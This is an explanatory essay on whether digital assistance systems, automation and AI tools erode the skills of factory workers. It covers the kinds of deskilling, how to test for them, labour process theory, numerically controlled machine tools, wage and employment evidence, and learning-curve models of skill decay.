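# Does digital assistance erode the skills of industrial workers?

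## What deskilling means and how it can be tested

Deskilling is the loss of skill from a kind of work, or from the people who do it, usually after a new technology or a new division of tasks arrives. In factories the technology is now largely digital: screens that show the next assembly step, projectors that light up the right parts bin, software that suggests why a machine has stopped, and machines that do the whole job. Employers buy these systems to cut errors, shorten stoppages and put new recruits to work sooner. It is hard to tell whether workers become less able to do the work themselves, because factories mostly measure work done with the systems switched on.

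Suppose a sealing machine on a packaging line stops with a temperature alarm. The operator enters the alarm into a diagnostic aid, reads that a worn temperature sensor is the most likely cause, replaces the sensor and restarts the line after ten minutes. If the aid is out of order but she understands how the heater, sensor and controller work together, she might check the sensor against a hand-held thermometer and need fifteen minutes. If she doesn't understand this, she might replace the heater, see the alarm return and wait two hours for a technician. When the aid is working, the plant's records show ten minutes in either case, so they don't measure her unaided performance, meaning how well she does the task without the aid. Nor do they distinguish an operator who never learned to find the fault from one who could find it five years ago but has since forgotten.

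### Assistance and automation on the shop floor

Moencks, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Workforce*, describe operator assistance systems as technology that interacts with operators and changes what they can do, mentally or physically, during a task. Such systems are usually sorted by the ability they support, as Li, Fast-Berglund and colleagues (2022) do for five industrial cases in *Exploration of digitalized presentation of information for Operator 4.0*. Physical assistance adds strength or precision, as an exoskeleton does for a worker who lifts all day. Sensory assistance picks up or passes on signals that the worker might miss, through cameras, position trackers, warning lights or vibrating gloves. Cognitive assistance helps with remembering, deciding and diagnosing, and ranges from work instructions on a tablet to software that ranks the likely causes of a fault.

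Systems also differ in how far they adjust to the person. Nijland, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypes of assistance systems and their impacts on manufacturing performance*, use Wandke's 2005 scheme. Fixed assistance gives everyone the same support, and customised assistance suits a task and user group chosen in advance by the designer. Adaptable assistance can be adjusted to the situation and the user's preferences, while adaptive assistance changes by itself as the worker, task or situation changes. An adaptive system might help a novice build skill by withdrawing its prompts as the novice improves, or it might hinder learning by stepping in so promptly that the novice never has to think.

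Much of the newer cognitive assistance runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), a feature on Microsoft's news site, reports that when a machine stalled at Rockwell's Singapore site, technicians used to search hundreds of pages of manual for the error code and its remedy. They now use an assistant that draws on the manuals, data from the manufacturing software and the expert knowledge of the site's workers. Some systems also take in images. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) reviews a model that interprets live pictures from the floor, and a group of software agents that diagnose faults from streaming machine data. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) proposes that operators change a machine's settings by asking in ordinary language.

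*Transforming Remanufacturing Automation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes operators in remanufacturing, the trade of restoring used products, who ask a language model for instructions or a diagnosis, ask for an explanation of its output, and then correct its plan. The article also treats relying less on experienced workers, for both knowledge and decisions, as necessary for further progress. It presents this as a benefit, although it is close to what people worry about with deskilling.

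All of this counts as assistance as long as the worker decides. Nijland and colleagues divide a task into four roles: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They count a technology as an assistance system only if it supports at least one of these roles and leaves the choice of option to the worker. An assistance system therefore supports a worker who still carries out the task or makes the decisions, while automation carries out a task that the worker used to do.

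The line between assistance and automation is harder to draw for AI agents than for a sewing machine that attaches pockets by itself. NVIDIA (2026) has published a blueprint for coordinating agents that investigate production issues, such as a failed circuit board. If an engineer reads the agents' findings and chooses the remedy, the repair as a whole is still an assisted task, but the software has taken over the investigation, which probably required most of the skill. So how a product is labelled matters less than which activities the worker still practises.

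### What an operator knows

Factories have tried to do without operators and have run into trouble. Moencks and colleagues recall that painting robots in General Motors' "lights-out" programme of the 1980s began to spray each other, and that Tesla, decades later, scrapped a conveyor network that did not work. Where people remain, their work is varied. Müller and Oehm (2018), in *Process industries versus discrete processing*, write that operators monitor and adjust the plant, compensate when the process drifts, and step in when an abnormal situation needs a diagnosis that the automation cannot provide.

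Industrial workers' expertise has at least four components. Manual dexterity is quick and accurate control of the hands, as in guiding fabric under a needle. Procedural skill is knowing the steps of a task, their order and their rules. Fault diagnosis is working out from symptoms why a machine or product has gone wrong, including when no rule fits. Process knowledge is understanding how the whole production process works and how one's own step fits into it. *Orienting the work‐based curriculum towards work process knowledge* (2010) stresses that process knowledge is "active" knowledge, which workers use directly in doing the job. Part of each component is tacit know-how, which a worker can use but cannot easily put into words, such as how to recognize the sound of a bearing that is about to fail.

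Li and colleagues distinguish a learning phase, when the operator reasons consciously about a new task, from an operational phase, when the operator relies on experience and familiar rules, and a disruptive phase, when something has gone wrong and the operator must combine rules with reasoning. Step-by-step instructions mainly replace effort in the learning phase, while a diagnostic aid replaces it during disruptions. Disruptions may be rare, so an operator could go months without reasoning through a fault, even though diagnosis is still officially part of the job.

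### Four claims under one word

People who say that technology deskills workers may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Job deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires, regardless of the worker's own abilities. Harry Braverman made the idea famous in 1974. On the packaging line, it would mean that the employer can now hire someone who has never diagnosed a fault, even if the present operator has lost none of her knowledge. Evidence for it comes from the content of jobs, so testing her ability would not settle the matter.

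Skill decay is a person's loss of an ability through lack of use, so it can only happen to someone who once had that ability. For example, five years ago the operator could find the faulty sensor in fifteen minutes. The aid has found it for her ever since, and today she would need an hour to find it herself.

Forgone learning is skill that a worker would have gained by doing a task unaided but did not. A recruit who starts on the line with the aid already in place has no earlier skill to lose. He may still improve, but more slowly than if he had worked out the faults himself. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) describes this among computer system administrators. AI lets them complete advanced tasks without the usual repetition, troubleshooting and mistakes, which may leave them with a long-term "learning debt".

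Medical authors call the extreme case "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with grouping it with deskilling, which here means the erosion of an ability already held, and "mis-skilling", which means learning the wrong lesson from faulty AI advice. *AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with the training years and deskilling with experienced clinicians. The term mis-skilling is useful for factories too, because an operator who has learned a bad rule from an assistant will do poorly without the assistant for a reason unrelated to disuse.

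Workers can lose process knowledge while keeping every separate skill. An operator may still swap sensors well but no longer know that a change of film supplier upstream alters the temperature at which the seal holds. Some of this knowledge is spread across the workers on a shift, so the plant can lose it when people retire or stop talking to each other, even if no individual forgets anything.

A job can become more demanding while the worker loses some skills. For example, a machinist who moves from operating a lathe to supervising six automated ones may have a more demanding job but become worse at turning metal by hand.

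### Unaided, before and after, with a comparison group

Finding out whether workers become less able requires testing them without the aid. In the basic design, all workers first take an unaided test. Some then get the assistance or automation, ideally assigned at random, while a comparison group continues without it. After some weeks or months, both groups take the unaided test again, on the same task and under the same conditions. A study of skill decay should also report the retention interval, the time between the end of practice and the test of remaining skill, because a result after six weeks may not hold after two years.

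Write C₀ and C₁ for the comparison group's average unaided score before and after, and A₀ and A₁ for the group with the aid, with higher scores better. If the two groups start level, so that C₀ = A₀, then

C₁ − A₁ = (C₁ − C₀) + (A₀ − A₁)

or in words:

**gap between groups = learning gained by the unaided group + skill lost by the aided group**

(If the groups do not start level, the right-hand side also includes the initial difference, C₀ − A₀.) The equation is arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the changes. It helps readers avoid mistaking the whole gap for decay. In the sewing experiment reported in *Evaluation of Manual Skill Degradation Due to Automation in Apparel Manufacturing* (2021), operators who stayed on manual machines cut their time per piece from 2.43 to 1.86 minutes over six weeks, while operators on automated machines went from 2.42 to 2.71 when they returned to manual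 work. About two thirds of the final 0.85-minute gap is the comparison group's improvement, and one third is actual loss.

The proportions of decay and forgone learning should depend on how experienced the participants are. Experienced workers have little left to learn, so a gap between two experienced groups will be nearly all decay. Among novices, the last term of the identity can even be negative. This happens when the aided group improves but by less than the unaided group, and the entire gap is then forgone learning.

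A study needs both the first test and the comparison group. With only a final test, the researcher can see a gap between the groups but cannot tell how much of it is lost skill and how much is forgone learning. With only one group, a fall in scores might reflect a new product variant or an ageing machine, and a rise might come from having taken the test before. The researcher would also miss forgone learning, because it does not lower anyone's score.

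Access to an aid can raise unaided performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested all of them unaided immediately afterwards and a week later. The students who had used AI scored higher both times, though their lead had shrunk by the second test. The lead lasted among those who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. The experiment covered one timed college assignment, which is very different from a year of work on an assembly line.

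### Why easier measures fall short

Output can conceal differences in skill when people work with an assistant, which matters because factories already record output and may be tempted to use it instead of testing skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem. A randomly chosen part of them had an AI assistant. Without it, the more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). With it, the difference was 0.139, so a manager who saw only the aided emails would have thought the two groups nearly equal. Everyone then answered follow-up questions unaided, and the difference among those who had used the assistant was 0.200, though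 the follow-up was a different exercise, so this figure is not strictly comparable with 0.139.

People who used the assistant heavily produced good emails whether or not they put in much effort, but their follow-up scores were substantially higher only if they also sustained their effort. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) concludes more generally that a record of work done with AI can look the same for someone who is practising and someone who is delegating. Cruces and colleagues found no erosion of skill, as people who had had access to the assistant did no worse afterwards than people who had not. However, the follow-up came immediately and concerned the same business problem, so it could not have detected decay over months.

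Asking workers about their skills is also easy, but their answers may not show whether those skills have declined. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed participants over three waves and inferred skill erosion partly from their confidence in solving problems and checking answers. But confidence can fall either because people have become less able or because they have become better judges of their limits. The study also reports that the share of participants who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, but this measures exposure to the supposed cause of deskilling rather than deskilling itself. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, is more careful and states that it collected perceptions and no data on competence. Many respondents worked where AI was still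 scarce, so their concern is unlikely to have come from seeing their own skills decline.

Research on factory assistants also relies on opinion. Kernan Freire (2024), in *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, spent two years studying voice assistants and chatbots in factories and gathered qualitative feedback. This feedback is valuable for understanding surveillance and relations with managers, but it cannot show whether anyone's skill changed. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three users rated an equipment assistant's answers to six prompts.

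Repeated surveys or tests also mislead if they reach different people each time. For example, ten operators might average 80 points on an unaided diagnosis test. If three who scored 95 retire and three recruits who score 50 replace them, the average drops to 66.5, although no one has lost any skill. If the plant had installed a diagnostic aid that year, the aid would seem to have caused the drop. Researchers have to test the same people twice to distinguish changes in workers' skills from the effects of turnover.

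Who gets the aid and who stays to the end can also distort the results. Managers may give a new system to their weakest operators, who then look deskilled by comparison, or to their best line, which hides a loss. Random assignment removes this problem at the start but does not stop people from leaving. In the sewing experiment, 7 of the 67 operators resigned and were left out of the analysis. If the workers who leave an automated line are those whose manual skill has slipped furthest, the scores of those who remain understate the loss. The loss may be overstated if the most skilled workers leave because the work has become dull, at least where the researcher compares group averages instead of each person's own change.

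### What studies of assistance systems have measured

Nijland and colleagues reviewed peer-reviewed studies from 2015 to 2024 that compared manufacturing work with an assistance system to the same work without one. Forty studies qualified, and they yielded 56 cases because several covered more than one system. The reviewers used cluster analysis to group similar cases into four types. They scored each reported effect as better, worse or not significantly different.

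| Type of system | Cases | Main effects during use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physical support for routine assembly | 12 | Lower physical demands; mixed effects on speed; some rise in mental demands |
| Visual guidance for routine assembly | 26 | Mostly fewer errors; almost no average effect on completion time; some rise in mental demands and frustration |
| Adaptive visual support for diagnosis in inspection and testing | 7 | Better performance in all six measurements |
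| Adaptive physical support for routine assembly | 11 | Lower physical demands; better performance in most measurements |

The review's results for diagnostic aids are encouraging for practical purposes, though they come from few cases, but it provides very little evidence on deskilling. It tabulates outcomes such as completion time, error rate and mental workload while the system is running, and none of them measures unaided performance after a period of use. Experiments make up 82% of the cases, and only 34% involved production workers. Nijland and colleagues conclude that the field lacks longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. They want such studies done with production workers, partly because comparing work with and without a system can miss how people use their skills and what chances they get to develop them.

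## Whether jobs come to require less skill

Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that employers gain by lowering the skill that jobs require, and that machinery helps them do it. His book revived Karl Marx's analysis of factory work and established labour process theory, a school of research on how employers turn the working time they pay for into actual work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces the school's history, including later members' objections to Braverman. Most evidence for and against his conclusion concerns job content, wages and employment.

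### Braverman's argument, premise by premise

In Braverman's argument, an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a set number of hours, but the contract does not settle how much she will produce in them. If only she knows how to do the job, she also has much control over its pace. Employers therefore gain by separating conception from execution, so that managers and engineers plan the work and workers carry out the plan. Braverman's main example was Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which used time-and-motion studies to break a task into small steps and then prescribed how to do each one. Small steps need little training, so the employer can hire lower-paid workers to do them.

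Later writers replied that employers can also gain by leaving some of the planning to workers. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, which is roughly Taylor's method, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom to benefit from their ability to adapt. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating their piece-rate quotas, so management got much of their effort by consent. Cheap labour is therefore only one thing an employer may want, and it probably matters less where the work often departs from the plan.

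Braverman's next premise is that machinery makes the separation possible. While craft knowledge existed only in workers' hands and heads, managers could not take it over. Once engineers build part of that knowledge into a machine, the worker who used to apply it may only have to tend the machine. But workers do not always go along with new technology. Qin and Cheon mention London bus drivers who left the performance monitors on their buses switched off. The machine may also matter less than how managers divide the work. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, used an 1899 US government study of hand and machine production to estimate how powered machinery affected skill in nineteenth-century factories. They attribute only 7–15% of the observed deskilling to powered machinery. Much of the rest may have come from splitting crafts into small steps, which does not require an engine.

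Braverman concludes that jobs come to need less skill and that workers, now easier to replace, lose bargaining power. Critics answer that new tasks arise, such as programming and repairing the machines. This is probably the most serious objection, but it holds only if production workers get the new tasks. If engineers get them, the factory as a whole may need more skill, but Braverman would still be right that jobs on the shop floor need less.

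### Numerically controlled machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts a piece of metal to shape. Traditionally, the machinist guides it with cranks and levers and, as the historian David Noble describes, judges the cut by touch, sound and sight. Numerical control replaces the machinist's movements with coded commands derived from a mathematical model of the part. A programmer can write these commands in an office. Because numerical control can almost literally separate planning the work from doing it, Braverman's argument should apply here if it applies anywhere.

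Noble argues in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that managers preferred numerical control to an alternative that depended on machinists. In 1946 and 1947 engineers at General Electric invented record-playback, in which the machine records a machinist's movements and then reproduces them. A skilled machinist would still have to make the recording for each new part. In 1946 the company had the largest strike in its history, over the replacement of machinists by less skilled workers, and its managers regarded record-playback's reliance on machinists as a defect. From 1949 the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control instead, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines performed poorly. Their developers had assumed that programming would be trivial, because they did not realise how much tacit knowledge machinists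 used.

Noble's history supports the premise that employers want control, though they had other reasons to adopt numerical control. According to an EBSCO reference article, the technique did weaken machinists' power, but it also solved the problem of automating general-purpose machine tools. Managers' hopes in the 1950s do not show what happened to machining jobs afterwards.

Studies of what happened have reached different conclusions. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, visited firms for a 1984 report on programmable automation. It found that operating a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than operating a conventional one, but that maintenance had become more challenging. Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, used wage surveys of US machinery manufacturers to trace the skill levels of 57 machining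 jobs over the 30 years in which numerical control spread. Depending on the measure, average skill fell by 1% or did not change significantly.

These results are compatible. The operator's job can become easier while the average skill required across the trade hardly changes, for example because other machining jobs become harder or because many shops keep their conventional machines. But Keefe's finding counts against a strong version of Braverman's thesis, which would predict a clear drop in that average after three decades.

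Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, goes further and concludes from a review of research that effective automation generally enhances human skills. But this describes what automation needs to work well, and a manager may not know it or may accept worse performance in return for cheaper labour.

An average across jobs also leaves out workers whose jobs disappeared. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) compares industries that were more and less exposed to computer numerical control between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries raised labour productivity and cut production employment. Some workers went back to school to retrain. Union members escaped the job losses, which suggests that workers' bargaining power depends on whether they are organised as well as how easily a machine can replace them.

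None of this research tested the same machinists before and after the change to computer control. Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, did test people, giving paper-and-pencil tasks to 30 machinists, 8 machine operators and 7 engineers to study the intellectual changes that computer control might bring. But they compared people with different training, so the design could not show whether anyone had gained or lost ability.

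### What happened to craftsmen's pay and numbers

*Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020) provides the broadest evidence in Braverman's favour. It combines wage reports from 169 countries between 1953 and 2008 with employment data from 146 countries between 1960 and 2016, and splits manufacturing employees into craftsmen, other production workers and white-collar workers. The International Labour Organization defines a craftsman as someone who understands the materials, the tools and all stages of the production process. The other production workers are machine operators and labourers. In a weaving mill, the craftsman is the loom fixer, who sets up, adjusts and repairs the looms, and the machine operator is the cloth weaver, who tends a row of looms and reports faults.

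Craftsmen used to earn much more than other production workers, although they had about as much schooling. Kunst takes the difference as a sign of skill gained through apprenticeship and experience. In the 86 countries with wage data for the whole period, the average premium fell from 31.8 log points (about 37%) in the 1950s to 8.3 (about 9%) in the 2000s. The fitted premium of loom fixers over weavers fell from 24 log points to 2.1.

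Craftsmen's relative numbers fell as well. In 44 countries with data from both before and after 1990, the average ratio of craftsmen to other production workers fell from 4.9 in the earlier year (typically around 1974) to 1.4 in the later one (around 2009). Because craftsmen's wages and share of employment both fell, employers must have wanted fewer craftsmen. If wages had fallen because more people were training as craftsmen, their share of employment should have risen. Kunst also finds that the declines went together with more capital-intensive production, as one would expect if machines were replacing craft tasks.

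Braverman wrote that capitalist production "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist", and Kunst concludes in a column on the findings that this may well be right for production workers. There are some reasons for caution:

- **Wages measure what a skill is worth to employers, which is different from how much skill a job takes.** Fixing a loom could be as hard as ever and still pay less because mills need fewer fixers.
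- **The employment evidence is weaker for rich countries.** In the 20 high-income countries, the craftsmen's share of manufacturing employment fell by an estimated 2.6 percentage points per decade, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The wage premium did fall significantly there, though only about half as much as in poorer countries.
- **The data follow occupations, not people.** The loom fixers of 2008 were mostly not the loom fixers of 1953, so nothing in the figures shows a fixer forgetting how to fix a loom.

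### Upskilling, polarisation and the tasks that remain

In Kunst's full sample, craftsmen's share of manufacturing employment fell by about 4 percentage points per decade, while the shares of white-collar workers and less skilled production workers each rose by about 2 points. Economists call this polarisation, meaning that employment grows at the top and bottom of the skill range and shrinks in the middle. It helps explain why many earlier studies found that technology raises the demand for skill. They compared white-collar workers with production workers as a single group, so they captured the growth in skilled office work but missed the shift from craftsmen to less skilled workers within production.

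Across whole economies in Europe and the United States, most of the decline in middle-paid work was matched by growth in better-paid work, according to research that Kunst cites. But David Autor's 2019 research found that among Americans without a college education, nearly all the occupational change between 1970 and 2016 was from middle-paid towards low-paid work. Kunst likewise finds little sign that machine operators and labourers gained skills comparable to those of the old craftsmen. New skilled tasks did arise, as Braverman's critics said, but they seem to have gone mostly to white-collar workers with more schooling.

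Whether automation lowers the skill a job requires depends on which tasks it takes over. Suppose a technician spends half the day filling in inspection records and half finding faults. If software takes over the records, the remaining work is harder on average, and fewer people could do it. Nearly anyone could do the remaining work if software took over the fault-finding instead. Both changes automate half the job, so a count of automated tasks would not distinguish them.

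*Digital technologies and the nature and routine intensity of work* (Szalavetz, 2021) gives examples from Hungarian factories of jobs that came to require more skill and jobs that came to require less. At one automotive company, software took over shift reports and other paperwork from line managers, who could then spend their time directing and helping operators. Each manager could also supervise fifty operators instead of ten, so the company needed fewer managers. Another automotive company ranks its welders in four categories by ability and experience. With a collaborative robot, or cobot, a category 1 welder straight from vocational school can do work that the company used to reserve for category 2 or 3.

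### Skill requirements in digitised plants

Baethge-Kinsky (2020), in *Digitized Industrial Work*, examined ten German industrial firms, nearly all in 2017. The research team interviewed 55 company experts, including managers and works council members, as well as 40 workers, and made 15 workplace observations of several hours each. It compared the digitised jobs with similar non-digitised jobs and with its institute's studies from the 1980s and 1990s. It did not follow the same workers over time.

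Baethge-Kinsky found no radical change and, on balance, a modest rise in skill requirements. Workers still needed their manual skills and their knowledge of the product, and many now also had to interpret process data or deal with faults in control software. One chemical plant was introducing up to 20 new products a year, sometimes with incomplete instructions, so its operators needed to know more about the process than before.

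Two machinery firms came close to repeating the early history of numerical control. Their systems passed orders directly to the machines, and managers expected to need little of their skilled workers' programming knowledge. At one firm, the general manager thought that a single experienced person could define the processes and the rest of the work would need no skilled workers. The firm's software wrote reliable programs, but they ran too slowly for large batches, and skilled workers had to improve them. Both firms tried using semiskilled workers, who repeatedly could not handle the work, and then had to provide training or reassign staff. Managers had wanted to do without skilled workers, much as Braverman would predict, but the technology was not good enough to let them. These observations date from 2017, so they are weak evidence about what current software can do.

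Skill requirements clearly fell in only one of the ten cases. There, a screen and coloured lights guided assemblers through short work cycles, and the system checked them almost continuously. "You can actually stop thinking when you're working", one assembler said. At an automotive supplier that also guided its assemblers by screen, a cycle lasted 20 to 30 minutes, checks were less frequent, and workers still needed to understand the product. The difference seems to come from how tightly the firm set up the system. Managers at the first plant began to discuss loosening theirs after they heard the result.

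Szalavetz is more pessimistic. She studied 14 companies in Hungary, using 20 interviews from the first half of 2020, workplace observation and company material. In one plant, blinking lights showed assemblers which part to pick next, so they no longer had to learn the logic of the assembly. She concludes that digital technology simplifies shop-floor work unless managers redesign jobs and train people, and that the benefits go mainly to workers who already have considerable skills. She interviewed people only once, so she could not observe anyone's skills changing. Only three interviewees were operators, and they talked mostly about the faster pace of work, whereas managers stressed that it had become more varied or easier.

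The German and Hungarian findings conflict less than they appear to. Six of Baethge-Kinsky's ten firms relied on skilled workers, and the clear case of deskilling was in semiskilled assembly. Szalavetz also found that work became richer for skilled maintenance staff and more routine for assemblers. It seems that digital systems tend to add to jobs that are already skilled and simplify those that are not, at least when managers take no steps to prevent it.

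*Impacts of Industry 4.0 on industrial employment in Germany* (Shuttleworth, Schmitz and Beier, 2022) compares survey answers from 109 people in industry in 2014 with answers from 105 in 2020. Among those who answered the question, 65% in 2014 and 67% in 2020 expected digital technology to raise the qualifications needed in manufacturing. For assembly, the shares were 45% and 49%. Few expected lower requirements in either year. The share expecting fewer manufacturing staff fell from more than half in 2014 to 37% in 2020.

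The two surveys used separate samples, so they do not show anyone changing their mind, or gaining or losing skill. The samples are also so small that differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, and people from very large companies made up 48% of the first sample but 35% of the second. A required qualification is also only a rough guide to the skill a job uses, since an employer may ask for a technician's certificate for a job that consists of following lights.

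### Assistance and autonomy

Autonomy is distinct from skill but affects it, because a worker who has few decisions to make has little opportunity to use her judgement. *Friend or foe* (Walczok, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Heidelberg University, reports three online experiments on how an intelligent assistance system changes assembly work. Participants read descriptions of imaginary workstations and rated them. In the first experiment, which concerned the assembly of simple products, 203 German and British blue-collar workers rated work with the system as giving more feedback on performance and requiring more information processing. The experiment revealed no drawbacks.

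The second experiment, with 169 German workers, used descriptions of more complex products. The assistance system again improved the ratings for feedback and information processing, but participants now thought it would leave workers less freedom to schedule their work, make decisions and choose their methods. A third experiment with 176 people gave the same result, whether or not the imagined worker switched tasks after an hour. A plausible explanation is that simple assembly offers little freedom, so a system that prescribes each step cannot reduce it much.

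Because participants were randomly assigned, we can be fairly confident that the described system caused the different ratings. But participants didn't assemble anything, and the experiments did not measure their skill or track them over months of use. Another study in the thesis followed 233 employees for a year, but it examined their fear of losing their jobs to technology. The experiments are best read as evidence of how workers expect an assistance system to affect a job. Qin and Cheon cite a similar result from a study by Holm and Lorenz, which found that workers at all skill levels have less autonomy when AI gives them orders.

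### From an easier job to a less able worker

At the company that ranks its welders, the job requires less skill on the day the cobot arrives, but a category 3 welder can still weld as well as she could the day before. Her skills could decay if the cobot does all the difficult welds from then on, but she may lose very little if she still does awkward joints by hand every week.

The category 1 welder faces a different risk, forgone learning. He can do the more advanced work right away, so the company has less reason to give him the years of practice that used to produce a category 3 welder, and he may never get that practice elsewhere. Baethge-Kinsky saw signs of this in Germany. At one machinery firm, the programming software learned from skilled workers' corrections, so they had fewer and fewer to make, and a newcomer would have had fewer chances to learn to make them.

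## How manual skills fade when a machine takes over

When a machine takes over a worker's task, she loses her skill over weeks or months without practice. The speed of the loss depends on the task and on how thoroughly she learned it. Psychologists have studied skill decay for over a century, mostly in students, soldiers and medical trainees. The sewing experiment in Pakistan provides rare evidence from a working factory.

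### How practice builds a skill and disuse weakens it

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes the three phases of learning a skill that the psychologists Fitts and Posner proposed in 1967. In the cognitive phase, a new sewing operator has to think about where the pocket goes and how to hold the fabric. In the associative phase, she applies the rules with few errors. In the autonomous phase, the movements take little attention, and she can keep getting faster after her accuracy has levelled off. Tatel adds that most people do not reach the autonomous phase during training, so a worker who moves to an automated machine soon after training has probably not fully learned the manual skill.

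There are two main explanations for why disuse weakens a skill. The first is that practice strengthens a memory trace of the correct movement, which decays when the person stops using it. The second is that things the person has learned since interfere with retrieving the old skill. Both would apply to an operator who spends a year loading an automated machine, since she stops practising the old movements and learns new ones for what looks like the same job. But if interference is the main cause, how much skill she loses depends on what she does during the year as well as how long it lasts.

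The earliest researchers experimented on themselves. Edgar Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another typist tested himself after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over eighty. Both men had lost skill, but they relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A worker's first attempt after a long break is therefore a poor guide to how long she will need to regain the skill.

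### Moving back along the learning curve

Industrial engineers describe the effect of practice with a learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed, using data from aircraft production, that labour time falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The teaching note *Learning Curves* gives the example of a manufacturer that needs 1,000 hours for its first oscilloscope, 900 for the second and 810 for the fourth. Each doubling brings the time down to 90% of what it was, so this is a 90% curve. The general formula is

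T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

where T(n) is the time for the nth unit and b measures how steeply the time falls. On an 80% curve, b = −log 0.8 / log 2, or about 0.32. (Wright applied the formula to the average time of all units so far. The version for single units, which the Management And Accounting Web calls Crawford's model, is more convenient here.)

Suppose a worker on an 80% curve needs 10 minutes for her first piece. Reaching the 64th piece takes six doublings, so she then needs 10 × 0.8⁶, or about 2.6 minutes. A machine now takes over the task for some months. A simple way to model what she forgets, which Hoffmann introduced in 1968 according to Peltokorpi and Jaber (2022), in *Interference-adjusted power learning curve model with forgetting*, is to subtract units of experience, which moves her back along her own curve. If she keeps a share r of her n units, the time she needs after the break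 is

T(after) = T(1) × (r × n)^(−b)

If she keeps a quarter of her experience, she works like someone who has made 16 pieces. That is four doublings, so each piece takes her 10 × 0.8⁴, or about 4.1 minutes. This is 56% longer than before the machine arrived, but still far less than a beginner needs. According to the model, she would have to make another 48 pieces to get back to 2.6 minutes.

Researchers disagree about what determines r. In the learn-forget curve model (Jaber and Bonney, 1996), forgetting depends on the length of the break, the worker's experience before it, and how fast the worker learned. Bailey found no link between forgetting and the speed of learning in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989). Paid participants spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and disassemble a mechanical apparatus, then returned up to 114 days later to repeat the task. Bailey measured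 forgetting as how much longer their first four attempts took on their return than their learning curves predicted. Among the 31 people with usable data, the amount learned and the time elapsed explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The participants were also poor judges of what they remembered, which is another reason to test workers instead of asking them. Sikström and Jaber still considered the interaction of learning and forgetting unresolved in *A numerical comparison of three potential learning and forgetting models* (2004).

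The simple model may also overestimate how much practice a worker needs to recover a skill. In the model, she relearns along the curve she first followed, so the worker in the example needs 48 pieces to regain what she first learned in 64, or three quarters of the original practice. But *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, cites a 1972 review in which people typically regained their former level in fewer than half the original number of trials.

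A factory's learning curve also reflects more than its workers' skill. A McGraw Hill textbook attributes part of the improvement to changes in methods, layout, tooling and design. The curve can therefore keep falling even if workers learn nothing, and a slow restart after a stoppage does not necessarily mean that anyone has forgotten how to do the job.

Many workers still do the manual task occasionally after a machine arrives. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes a model that fits this case, in which a person masters some parts of a task while forgetting others. If w is the probability of mastering a part in a given period and u is the probability of forgetting one, the person's skill levels off at w/(w + u). With invented values of 9% a week for w and 3% for u, a worker levels off with 75% of the task mastered. If automation halves her practice and w falls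 to 4.5%, she settles at 60%. With no practice, she would eventually drop to zero. The model shows why a worker who practises less might settle at a lower level instead of losing the skill completely.

### How much people lose, and how soon

The best-known attempt to measure skill decay is a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. They collected 189 data points from 53 articles that tested people before and after a period without practice. They expressed each change in standard deviations. At −1, someone who was average at the end of training would drop to about the 16th percentile of the scores at that time. Tatel gives these results by retention interval:

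| Retention interval | Number of effect sizes | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Average skill loss in the study's table does not grow steadily with time, although summaries such as the one on the economics site Econlib (2016) usually describe a decline from almost nothing on the first day to −1.4 after more than a year. The loss is more than twice as large after 8–14 days as after 29–90 days. People surely do not recover a skill by neglecting it for longer, so it is more likely that the studies with different intervals used different tasks. Half of the data came from intervals of a week or less, and only three effect sizes came from intervals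 of more than a year. The table is good evidence that people lose skills they don't use, but a poor basis for predicting when a particular worker will have lost one.

Arthur and colleagues also found that skill at physical tasks decayed less than skill at cognitive ones (−0.75 against −1.15), which is mildly reassuring about manual work. But accuracy suffered much more than speed (−1.02 against −0.33), so a worker who returns to a manual task may produce more defects even if she seems to work at nearly her old pace.

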